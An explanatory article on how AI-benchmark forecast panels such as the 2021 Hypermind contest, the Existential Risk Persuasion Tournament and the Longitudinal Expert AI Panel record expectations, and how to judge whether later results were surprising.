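# Forecast panels that record expectations for AI benchmarks before results are known

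## What a recorded forecast must contain before a result can be called surprising

A forecast panel for AI benchmarks is a group of people who write down in advance what score they expect AI systems to reach on a named test. Some panels are standing groups of experts, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Others are open yearly surveys, such as AI Digest's, or question pages on public platforms like Metaculus and Manifold. The organisers later compare the forecasts with the results. Commentators often call a new score shocking or right on schedule, and a panel's record is one of the few ways to check such a remark against what anyone expected at the time, though whether the check works depends on what the organisers wrote down.

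### Benchmarks and best scores

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. The dataset represents some task, and the metric summarises a system's performance as a single number. A typical example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model reasons about each problem, may run code, and then submits a short Python function that returns its answer. It gets one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one.

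The state of the art on a benchmark is the highest score any system has achieved by a given date. Benchmark forecasts usually concern this score, so forecasters have to consider every laboratory that might submit a result, including those with unreleased models.

A benchmark score is much narrower than the ability people infer from it. Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset, however large, can represent something as broad as "language understanding". *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which draws on the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, adds that few benchmarks, if any, have passed a proper test of whether they measure the concept they claim to. If a panel forecasts a benchmark result incorrectly, it was wrong about the score, but it takes further evidence to conclude that it was also wrong about AI.

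The forum post *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* points out that most benchmark scores have no natural unit, so ten points near the bottom of a scale may represent much more or much less progress than ten points near the top. Its author disclaims any real background in statistics, but the point seems right, and it means that knowing a result was thirty points above the forecast is not enough to show how large the surprise was.

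### Why memory is a poor substitute

Asking people after a result is out whether they had expected it is unreliable, because they misremember in a consistent direction. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) is the classic demonstration. Before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked Israeli students for the probability of various outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Later, without having warned them, they asked the same students to recall their numbers. About three-quarters of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% when the two tasks were two weeks apart and 84% when they were three to six months apart. The effect was much weaker for events the students thought had not happened.

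The same data show the effect on surprise. The students reported that 16% of the events they had originally given a 5% chance had happened. Going by the probabilities they recalled, almost nothing they had thought unlikely had happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of an earlier paper, reports that people also overestimate what others knew beforehand and are largely unaware that the outcome has influenced them.

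Participants in a later study, *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, shifted their recalled expectations towards the outcome, as the older studies would predict, yet they rated that outcome as less foreseeable than they had before it happened. People can apparently feel surprised and still misreport what they had predicted, so neither the feeling nor the memory is adequate evidence that a result was surprising.

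In *Predict science to improve science*, the economists DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) make a similar complaint about research in general, that scientists often judge a new finding by how surprising it is, but nobody systematically collects what they believed before the study. They propose gathering predictions first and comparing the result with the average expert prediction. This is much better than relying on memory, but it still leaves out a good part of what a reader needs.

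### What goes into the record

A recorded forecast first needs a freeze date, the moment after which it no longer changes and can serve as the prior expectation. Suppose a survey accepts answers from November to January, and a laboratory announces a record score in December. People who answered in November and January had different information, so a later reader needs to know which forecasts to compare with the final result. On a platform where people revise their answers daily, the reader has to choose the freeze date, and that choice can determine whether the result looks surprising.

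The record also needs a resolution rule, written beforehand, for settling each question once its outcome is known. Fischhoff and Beyth discovered this need by luck. They had added a questionnaire asking the students what had happened on Nixon's trips, and the students often disagreed with one another and with press reports.

A model often has several scores on the same benchmark because evaluators run the test differently. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software-repair tasks, changing only the scaffold (the software that runs the model as an agent and gives it tools) moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. A question that asks only for "the best score on SWE-bench Verified" can have more than one defensible answer on the same day. Usable criteria specify whose figures count, on which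 version of the benchmark, with what tools, and by what date.

The last requirement is a stated spread, meaning how far from the central guess the forecaster thought the result might fall. Ziegel notes in the lecture slides *Proper scoring rules* that a single best guess does not quantify uncertainty.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster predicts the best score on a benchmark at the end of next year, on a scale from 0 to 100. Her median is 40, meaning she thinks the score is equally likely to land above or below 40. If the record contains only this median, a reader can calculate that it was off by one point if the result is 41 and by 30 points if the result is 70, but can't tell whether a 70 would have surprised her. She may have been sure the score would fall within a point or two of 40, or she may have thought anything from 20 to 75 was plausible.

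Suppose the forecaster also gives quartiles of 30, 40 and 55. She sees one chance in four of a score below 30 and one in four of a score above 55. A result of 41 falls in the middle half of her distribution, at about the 52nd percentile if she spread her belief evenly between 40 and 55. A one-point difference from her median would often mean nothing anyway. When Epoch AI ran one open model on the 198 multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond under different prompts and settings, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

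A result of 70 is much harder to judge. It lies above her upper quartile, so she gave at most a 25% chance to a score that high, but her quartiles of 30, 40 and 55 are consistent with very different probabilities within that limit. She might have put 24 of those 25 percentage points between 55 and 70, leaving 1% for anything higher, or she might have spread all 25 evenly from 55 to 100, which gives about a 17% chance to a score of 70 or more.

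The forecaster recorded only her three quartiles, so no later calculation can show how unlikely she thought a score of 70 was. An analyst can fit a smooth curve through the quartiles and read off an exact percentile for 70, but that percentile depends on the shape of curve the analyst chose. Asking her for a 90th percentile would have helped. If she had put it at 80, the 70 would fall between her 75th and 90th percentiles and be a mild surprise at most. If she had put it at 60, the 70 would fall in her top tenth, but a reader still could not tell whether she gave a score that high one chance in eleven or one in a thousand.

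### Outcome percentiles, calibration and scoring

The measure needed in the example is the outcome percentile, which is the share of a forecast distribution that lies below the result. If F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to a score of x or less, then a result of x has an outcome percentile of 100 × F(x), treating the score as continuous. Statisticians call F(x) the probability integral transform, and *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes it as a cornerstone of forecast evaluation. A percentile near 100 means that the systems did better than almost everything the forecaster allowed for, and one near 0 means the reverse. The measure avoids the problem of missing units, because it expresses the gap in terms of the forecaster's own uncertainty. A group's outcome percentile also depends on how the organisers pool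 the individual distributions.

Calibration is agreement, over many forecasts, between the stated probabilities and what happens. A calibrated forecaster finds about a tenth of the results above her 90th percentiles and about half above her medians. Gneiting and colleagues stress that calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, so it can't be judged from the forecasts alone, and a single result is very little evidence of it. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who answers twenty questions should expect one result to land above her 95th percentile. Misses on AI benchmarks are also harder to count, because one strong new model can raise the scores on many benchmarks in the same month, so ten misses in one year may be closer to one independent miss than to ten.

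All this assumes that forecasters report what they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a proper scoring rule as one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their true probabilities. One example is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she exaggerates to 90%, and 0.30 if she claims certainty. The paper also discusses proper rules for quantiles and intervals, so a survey that collects only quartiles can still reward honesty, even though quartiles don't show exactly where a benchmark score of 70 fell in a forecaster's distribution.

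### Four reasons a result can differ from its forecast

A high outcome percentile shows that the result was unlikely under the forecast as written, but not why. There are at least four possible explanations.

The first explanation is that AI systems improved more, or less, than the forecaster expected, which is what most people mean when they call a result surprising. For example, a laboratory may have found a better training method or used far more computing power than anyone had assumed. This is the interesting case, but it is hard to establish directly, so analysts mostly do it by ruling out the other three.

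A result may seem surprising because the forecaster lacked information that was available. A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows how much this can matter even when a forecaster is well calibrated. Each round, the simulation draws a number μ from a bell curve centred on zero, then draws the outcome from a second bell curve centred on μ. One forecaster sees μ and centres her forecast on it. The other never sees μ and always issues the same wider curve around zero. Gneiting and colleagues call this forecaster climatological, after weather forecasts based on historical averages. Over 10,000 rounds, both produce the even spread of outcome percentiles that calibration requires. But when μ and the outcome are both 2, the result is at the 50th percentile of the informed forecast and at about the 92nd percentile of the climatological one. The outcome seems unusually high only to the forecaster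 who did not see μ. Similarly, a benchmark panellist may not know that some model reached 38 last week. Survey organisers can guard against this by showing every panellist the current best score and recording what they showed.

A forecaster may also have answered a different question from the one on the page. The blogger titotal documents a case in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. According to a report on the panel, the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The survey had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. A third question, easily confused with both, is how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common answer.

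Even a careful reasoner can give one probability that progress will be rapid and another that a panel will judge it rapid. In titotal's illustration, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects the panel to choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. That person should put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 36%. At least one respondent, a superforecaster (a person selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments), admitted to having misread the item. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its text, but defended the design because researchers can score a future panel's vote, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. That defence is fair, but the wording that made the question scoreable also made it easier to misread. Benchmark questions are less likely to be misread in this way, though readers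 may still be unsure whether a developer's own announcement counts towards the "best score".

Finally, the benchmark may change between the forecast and the result. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. For its index of model capabilities, Epoch AI puts the first version's error rate at 43% for Tiers 1–3, the main body of the test, and rescales old scores so that the highest achievable score becomes 100%. By that rule, a score of 40% on the old problems corresponds to about 70% on sound ones. The forecaster with a median of 40% could therefore have been exactly right about the models and still have seen a result of 70%.

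A benchmark can also change while its problems stay the same. The changelog in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that on 12 February 2026 the organisation upgraded its scaffolding, environments and token limits for that test, and that the models it re-evaluated scored significantly higher. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a less visible change. The company found signs that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions during training, and that models which had seen a problem were more likely to solve it. It concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test, and stopped reporting them. A forecaster who judged those models' coding ability correctly could still have predicted too low a score.

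## Two forerunners: the 2021 Hypermind contest and the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, asked forecasters how AI systems would score on four benchmarks over the next four years. His research group had built one of them, a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH, and he expected it to stay hard for some time. The contest ran on Hypermind, where forecasters compete for prize money. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy funded the forecasts, and its *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* lists a $147,180 contract with the platform from March 2021.

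### What the Hypermind crowd expected

Besides MATH, the contest covered MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level, and Something Something v2, which tests whether a system recognises what happens in short videos. The fourth question was about robustness, measured as the share of CIFAR-10 images a system still classifies correctly after someone alters them to fool it. For each benchmark, forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

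Prizes for each benchmark totaled $5,000, split across the four dates, with more for the later ones. Steinhardt counted 60 to 70 participants, so the prizes averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 per date. Hypermind typically pays its forecasters under a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest answers.

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The crowd's central forecasts were 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt thought these forecasts were bold. He wrote at the time that he had expected much slower progress, and that the forecast of more than 50% by 2025 had changed his mind about the coming years.

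| Benchmark | Central forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result | Inside the crowd's 90% credible interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |

If the four intervals had been well calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. The true figure is somewhat higher because MATH and MMLU both depend on progress in language models. The number of misses is therefore only moderate evidence against the crowd's calibration, and the size of the MATH miss is much stronger evidence. Steinhardt plotted the results on the forecast distributions and found both the MATH and MMLU scores in the far tails.

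The MATH result also depended on the exact closing date. Google published the 50.3% score, from its Minerva model, on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed on 29 June, the crowd's 12.7% forecast would have been too high and a reader could have concluded that progress was slow. Later results show that the crowd had underestimated progress. By June 2023 the best score was 69.6%, against the 21% the crowd had forecast in 2021, and a small change in the deadline would not have closed that gap.

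### Steinhardt's reading of the misses

Steinhardt concluded that progress had been significantly faster than forecasters expected on ordinary capabilities and somewhat slower on robustness. He found the slower progress on robustness worrying for safety. But the robustness result was less than four points below the forecast and inside the crowd's interval, so it is weak evidence of a general lag.

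He also considered whether the forecasters had done a bad job. The prizes were small, so the best forecasters may have stayed away. Hypermind's interface also capped the standard deviation that forecasters could enter on some questions. Forecasters who thought a wide range of scores was plausible could not enter a distribution that wide, so their forecasts would understate how likely they thought a high score was.

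Eli Lifland, one of the participants, had complained about these limits in 2021 and later estimated how much they mattered to him. On MATH he had not used the full width the interface allowed, and he was 90% sure that with a better one the result would still have landed above his 95th percentile. On MMLU he saw about a 40% chance that a free choice of distribution would have brought the result inside his 90% interval. The MATH surprise therefore survives the objection fairly well, while the MMLU surprise could partly come from the software. Lifland missed badly on two questions and still placed 70th of 146 in the 2022 round, slightly above average, according to his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*. (That is a larger field than Steinhardt's count.)

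The best check on the forecasters' skill came from a second group. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a team with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026, and its members could enter any distribution they liked. Minerva reached 50.3% in 2022, which was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. They had therefore thought there was about a 75% chance that the best score in 2026 would still be lower than that.

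One reader of Steinhardt's results argued that the forecasters should have been much less certain from the start. Researchers had tried only a few models on MATH in 2021, and scores on a new benchmark can jump once people work on it. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Given that precedent, he thought the forecasters should have put more than a 5% chance on even a score of 80% on MATH. He admitted he was speaking in hindsight, but the LAMBADA figures were available in 2021. Some of the surprise may therefore have come from neglecting the history of earlier benchmarks rather than from anything unusual in Minerva.

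Steinhardt also suggested that the median machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the Hypermind crowd, though he acknowledged that his evidence was thin. He had written down his surprise at the forecasts, but without numbers. His students considered him more optimistic about progress than most researchers, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was too hard to be worth releasing. Nobody had collected researchers' forecasts in advance, and he urged researchers to register theirs for the next round.

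### A second year with experts on the record

Steinhardt followed his own advice and made predictions for June 2023 after a one-hour exercise with his research group, which he published in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022). His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with the results. The MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was 86.4%, at the 66th.

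*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites both percentiles as part of a pattern in which forecasters again underestimated progress. But a result at the 41st percentile means that Steinhardt had slightly overestimated progress, and neither result would have surprised him.

In the second round, the Hypermind crowd did well on MATH and badly on MMLU, where the result again fell far outside its forecast distribution. Its forecasts closed on 14 August 2022, four weeks after Steinhardt published his, so it had more information than he did. He had publicly warned that the crowd's MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low, since combining the methods of two existing models would give about 74.2%. A participant wondered whether the crowd's figure included old forecasts that nobody had updated. If so, an unclear freeze date explains part of the apparent surprise. The same participant suspected that Hypermind's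 display of current scores, which gave everyone the same baseline, had pulled less informed forecasters downwards.

Steinhardt now thought that experts had done better than generalists, the reverse of his impression a year earlier. He attributed the change partly to selection, because experts who volunteer a forecast are more likely to be right, and partly to effort, because the expert views he had in mind the first time came from hallway conversations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same change as an improvement in machine-learning researchers' calibration by the second year. The record can't support that, because it contains no researchers' distributions from the first year, and two results in the second year are far too few to establish calibration.

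### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether accuracy on short-term questions was correlated with particular views of long-term risk. AI benchmarks were only a small part of the tournament.

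According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first submitted forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members argued again and resubmitted their forecasts. The incentives rewarded both accurate predictions and written reasons that helped others predict better. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 31 October 2022 as the date forecasters stopped updating.

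By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI outcomes. One concerned QuALITY, a reading test with questions about long passages. Another concerned the year an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for school students. AI reached that level in July 2025.

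| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold level by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For a benchmark score, such a figure is most sensibly read as the chance of a result at least as high as the one that occurred. On that reading, the MATH result was at about the 91st percentile for superforecasters and the 79th for domain experts. The QuALITY result hardly surprised the experts, and they had given results at least as high as those on MATH and MMLU between a one-in-five and a one-in-four chance. Only the Olympiad result would count as a major surprise to both groups.

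The superforecasters' probabilities imply at most a 2.3% chance, or about one in 43, that all four outcomes would happen, because 2.3% was their forecast for the least likely one. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about one in 32,000, which would be damning if the questions were independent, but they obviously weren't. The implied chance could still be far below one in 43, depending on how closely the superforecasters thought the outcomes were linked, which nobody asked them.

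The experts' figure for MATH also depends on how one summarises the group's forecasts. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the AI experts in the XPT had a median of 80% for the best score in 2024 and a 95th percentile of 95%. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked on Metaculus for the best score by the start of 2025 and resolved at 94.8%. If the XPT question settled near the same value, the experts' summary distribution implied a probability of a little over 5% for a result that high, compared with the 21.4% that the Institute reports. The rules for what counted may have differed, and so may the pooling method. Averaging everyone's distributions keeps the high probabilities of a few very optimistic experts, while a summary built from the group's typical percentiles loses them.

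### Why simple rules did as well as people

Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters beat neither a rule that predicted no change nor one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

People expected too little change on the AI questions, and forecasting no change at all would have been even less accurate. The overall comparison differs because it averages across very different subjects. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly. A forecaster gains little accuracy by departing from the current state or trend on such questions, and often loses some.

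Climate technology is the clearest case. Superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and domain experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Predicting no growth in carbon capture would almost certainly have produced a smaller error than either group's forecast. Because of questions like these, simple rules can do well on average even though people did better than the no-change rule on AI.

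The same two climate examples also help explain why the Institute found superforecasters and experts nearly identical in accuracy overall, even though the superforecasters did much worse on the four AI outcomes. In the climate examples, the superforecasters were closer to the truth, again because they expected less change. A general habit of expecting slow change would produce both results. The AI misses would then reflect a habit that works well on other questions more than a mistaken view of AI in particular. Two climate questions are weak evidence, but they are a reason to be careful about using the AI misses to judge how well superforecasters understood language models.

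### One set of answers, several years of releases

Readers can partly trace one revision in the XPT. In the first stage, which centred on July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, because they had not taken into account Minerva's new record of 50.3%. They gave much higher forecasts in the final stage, which centred on October. The new record is a likely cause, but by then they had also argued with the experts, and one participant had cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate progress. Comparing the two stages therefore does not separate the effect of the release from the effect of the discussion.

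The XPT has no forecasts from after 31 October 2022. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, a fine-tuned GPT-4 scored 69.6% on MATH, and the MATH record had reached 94.8% by the start of 2025. The dates of these results don't show which release surprised the XPT's participants, because that depends on what they expected just before it. A participant who raised her forecasts sharply after GPT-4 might have found everything that followed unremarkable, while one who changed nothing would have been surprised again in 2024, even if both had given the same forecasts in October 2022.

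Other forecasters had come to expect faster progress. In August 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave about a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the XPT superforecasters' 95th percentile, and about a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. The superforecasters had given each of these outcomes a 5% chance ten months earlier. So by the summer of 2023, at least those following the subject could have foreseen much of the gap that the Institute reported in 2025. It is unknown whether the XPT's own members would have agreed.

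One forecaster in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT wrote that he had not answered the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Some of the apparent progress after the freeze date may therefore reflect results a laboratory already had when the other participants answered.

The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Those forecasts will be more than seven years old when the question closes, and if they are far off, it would be even harder to tell when they went wrong than it was for the misses of 2025. The Institute's later panel, LEAP, repeats some questions in later waves, so readers can see how forecasts change between releases.

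## How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects forecasts

Unlike the XPT, LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute started the panel in June 2025 and plans to survey its members about once a month for at least three years. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to create it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and the results of the first three survey rounds, which the Institute calls waves.

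### Who is on the panel

The Institute looked in four fields for the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. It invited computer scientists with many citations or with highly rated papers at the main machine-learning conferences, and economists who were prominent in general or studied AI. It also invited people from industry who had helped build leading models, and technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. The policy experts came mostly from think tanks. The Institute also drew on *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of influential people in AI, and it asked invitees to suggest others, including two people they expected to disagree with.

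| Group | Members at launch | Where the Institute found them | Pay per survey | Median time per survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | Publications, AI companies, think tanks, referrals | $166.67 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Top performers in earlier forecasting tournaments | $83.33 | 90 minutes |
| Public | About 1,400 | Engaged participants in the Institute's past studies | $8 | 29 minutes |

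The Institute's lists for the four fields eventually held 4,013 people, of whom 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. The share was 3.5% in industry. The other 59 experts on the panel probably joined through referrals or the *TIME* lists. Superforecasters were far more willing to take part; the Institute invited 67 and ended up with 60.

A low response rate matters if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with using resources to do the most good, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. The Institute uses raking, a standard polling method that weights answers so that the sample matches the invitation list on traits such as age, experience and employer, but this barely changed the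 headline results.

That is reassuring about the traits the Institute measured, but less so about traits it didn't measure. Weighting raises laboratory staff to 16% of the sample, so each one counts about double. If the laboratory staff who find time for monthly surveys expect unusually slow progress, raking roughly doubles their influence without making them more representative of laboratory staff as a whole.

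### What a panelist does

Each survey contains five or six forecasting questions. Panelists see some background, a recent historical figure where one exists, and the rules for settling the question. They give a probability for a yes-or-no event, and usually their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for a quantity. As in the earlier worked example, these percentiles don't show how likely different values above the 75th are. The Institute estimates those probabilities with a fitted curve, which Murphy and colleagues warn may be less reliable in the tails.

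Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. Experts wrote 92 words per answer on average, and all groups together wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves. These explanations can show when people have interpreted a question differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) describes a question on the probability that AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians have solved one of these seven famous problems. The median expert said 60%, but a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more. People with high forecasts tended to read "substantially assist" more broadly than people with low ones, so some of the disagreement came from the wording. In Wave 3, the Institute dropped a question about AI in schools because forecasters had read it in opposing ways.

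Several panelists skip questions they have inside information about, as did the forecaster who already knew GPT-4's MMLU score. The panel's forecasts on those questions therefore leave out some of the people best placed to predict a laboratory's next result.

Panelists can revise their answers for a short period, and the Institute uses each person's final version. The end of the survey window is therefore the safest freeze date for a wave, although some forecasts may be several weeks older. Wave 2, for example, ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025.

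### Payment and resolution

The fees in the table do not depend on accuracy. The Institute adds prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations, and it scores the forecasts with proper scoring rules. It uses the Brier score for yes-or-no questions. For percentiles, it uses a rule whose penalty depends on whether the result is above or below the forecast. If a forecaster's 75th percentile for a benchmark score is 55 and the result is 70, the penalty is 0.75 times the 15-point gap, or 11.25. If the result is 40, the penalty is 0.25 times 15, or 3.75. A forecaster who believes there is a 25% chance of a score above 55 can't lower her expected penalty by giving a different answer. For each point she moved her answer up, for example, a small change would lower the penalty by 0.75 with 25% probability and raise it by 0.25 with 75% probability, which cancel out.

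How well this works depends on the prizes. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for top performers can reward extreme forecasts, and they leave the full method of calculating prizes to a later update. Many LEAP questions resolve at the end of 2030 or in 2040, well after the three years the Institute has committed to running the panel. A prize that far off gives forecasters little reason to spend another half hour on a forecast, so the incentives are probably strongest for the short-term questions.

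The Institute prefers to settle questions with published data from a named source. If the source disappears, the Institute consults at least three experts from outside the panel. For questions with no suitable data, it plans to ask LEAP members on the resolution date for their best estimate of the true value. This allows the forecasts to be scored, but if the panel still shares a mistaken belief on that date, that belief would count as the right answer.

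### Asking the same question again

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first comparison of answers to a repeated LEAP question. The comparison comes from Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

The repeated question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster and writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. Panelists gave the probability that AI's impact by 2040 would fall at each level from 5 to 10, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Institute then calculated each person's expected level by multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results. A combined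 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

| Group | Mean expected level, Wave 1 (summer 2025) | Mean expected level, Wave 8 (spring 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The average revision was modest, since moving 20 percentage points of probability from level 8 to level 9 would raise an expert's expected level by 0.20. But that average combines larger individual changes in both directions, with 15% of participants raising their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowering it by more than one. Some of this movement may be noise, since people who have forgotten their answers from nine months earlier will not reproduce them exactly.

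Because the Institute compared the same people, new panel members cannot explain the shift. The published totals also rose. The Institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), reports that experts in Wave 1 gave AI a 63% chance of reaching at least level 8, and the Wave 8 figures add up to 70%. This increase is consistent with the matched comparison, but some of it could come from changes in who answered.

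People leaving the panel can distort even the matched comparison. Wave 2 had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The number of experts who responded fell by 4% in Wave 3, to roughly 266. The size of the drop in experts from Wave 1 to Wave 2 is unclear. Murphy and colleagues put it at 23%, but that would imply about 360 experts in Wave 1, more than the 339 they say completed at least one of the first three surveys. If no more than 339 took part in Wave 1, the drop was at most 18%.

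The experts who stayed through Wave 8 raised their forecasts by 0.20. If a third of the original experts had left by then, and would have lowered their forecasts by 0.20 because they had become less impressed by AI, the average change across all the original experts would be only about +0.07. There is no evidence that the people who left thought this way. But losing interest in AI is a plausible reason to stop answering monthly surveys about it, and weighting by age or employer would not correct for that.

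Taking part may also change people's views. Panelists can read the published results and compare their answers with everyone else's, as the Institute intends. The gap between experts and superforecasters on the Richter question fell from 0.36 to 0.17 levels. Both groups may have reacted to the same new models, or the superforecasters may have seen the experts' forecasts and moved towards them.

The Institute considers this question too subjective to resolve, so there will be no result to show which group was right. In Wave 1 it offered ten $200 prizes for the best explanations instead of rewarding accuracy. The comparison shows that the panel's views changed, but not whether they became more accurate. The Institute plans to repeat its recurring questions once a year, and repeating a question with a measurable answer would provide better evidence of surprise. Even then, the most recent forecast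 could be almost a year old when a new model is released.

### Delays before publication

The Forecasting Research Institute released the first three waves together on 10 November 2025. For Wave 2, that was eight weeks after the survey closed and twelve weeks after it opened. By Wave 8, the delay after closing had fallen to about three weeks. That survey closed on 11 May 2026, and the Institute published the results on 2 June.

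Some delay in publishing forecasts is useful, because panelists who can't see one another's answers are more likely to make independent mistakes, which tend to cancel out in the average. But a long delay makes the record easier to misread. Someone who came across the Wave 2 forecasts in November 2025 might have compared them with that month's models, even though the forecasters knew only those of late summer. Outsiders also have to trust the Institute that the forecasts came before any results released between the survey and publication. There is no sign that the Institute altered anything, but publishing the answers as soon as each window closed would remove the need for this trust.

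The short summaries can also cause misunderstandings. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complains that the Institute's post on Wave 5 lost nuance that was in the full report. Good Judgment maintains the list of superforecasters and has an interest in how people see them, but the advice to check the full report is sound.

### Baselines that later changed

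Showing panelists the current figure helps only if the figure is right. In Wave 3, the Institute asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist, and showed panelists a baseline of 2%. The paper behind that estimate was later revised to give a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%.

The experts' median forecast for 2030 was 18%. That is nine times the baseline they saw and a little over four times the revised one, so it can look very bold or fairly moderate depending on the baseline. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market page that quotes the Institute's original summary, gives expert forecasts of 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027. The experts' 2025 forecast was double the baseline they had seen, but according to the revised estimate, American workers had probably reached 4% before the survey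 began.

A forecaster who expected use to quadruple by 2027 would have forecast 8% from the old figure and about 16% from the new one. If the result is 12%, the first forecast looks too low and the second too high, though she expected the same growth in both cases. The question also resolves based on a future edition of the same study or a similar one, so whatever raised the 2024 estimate may also raise the result.

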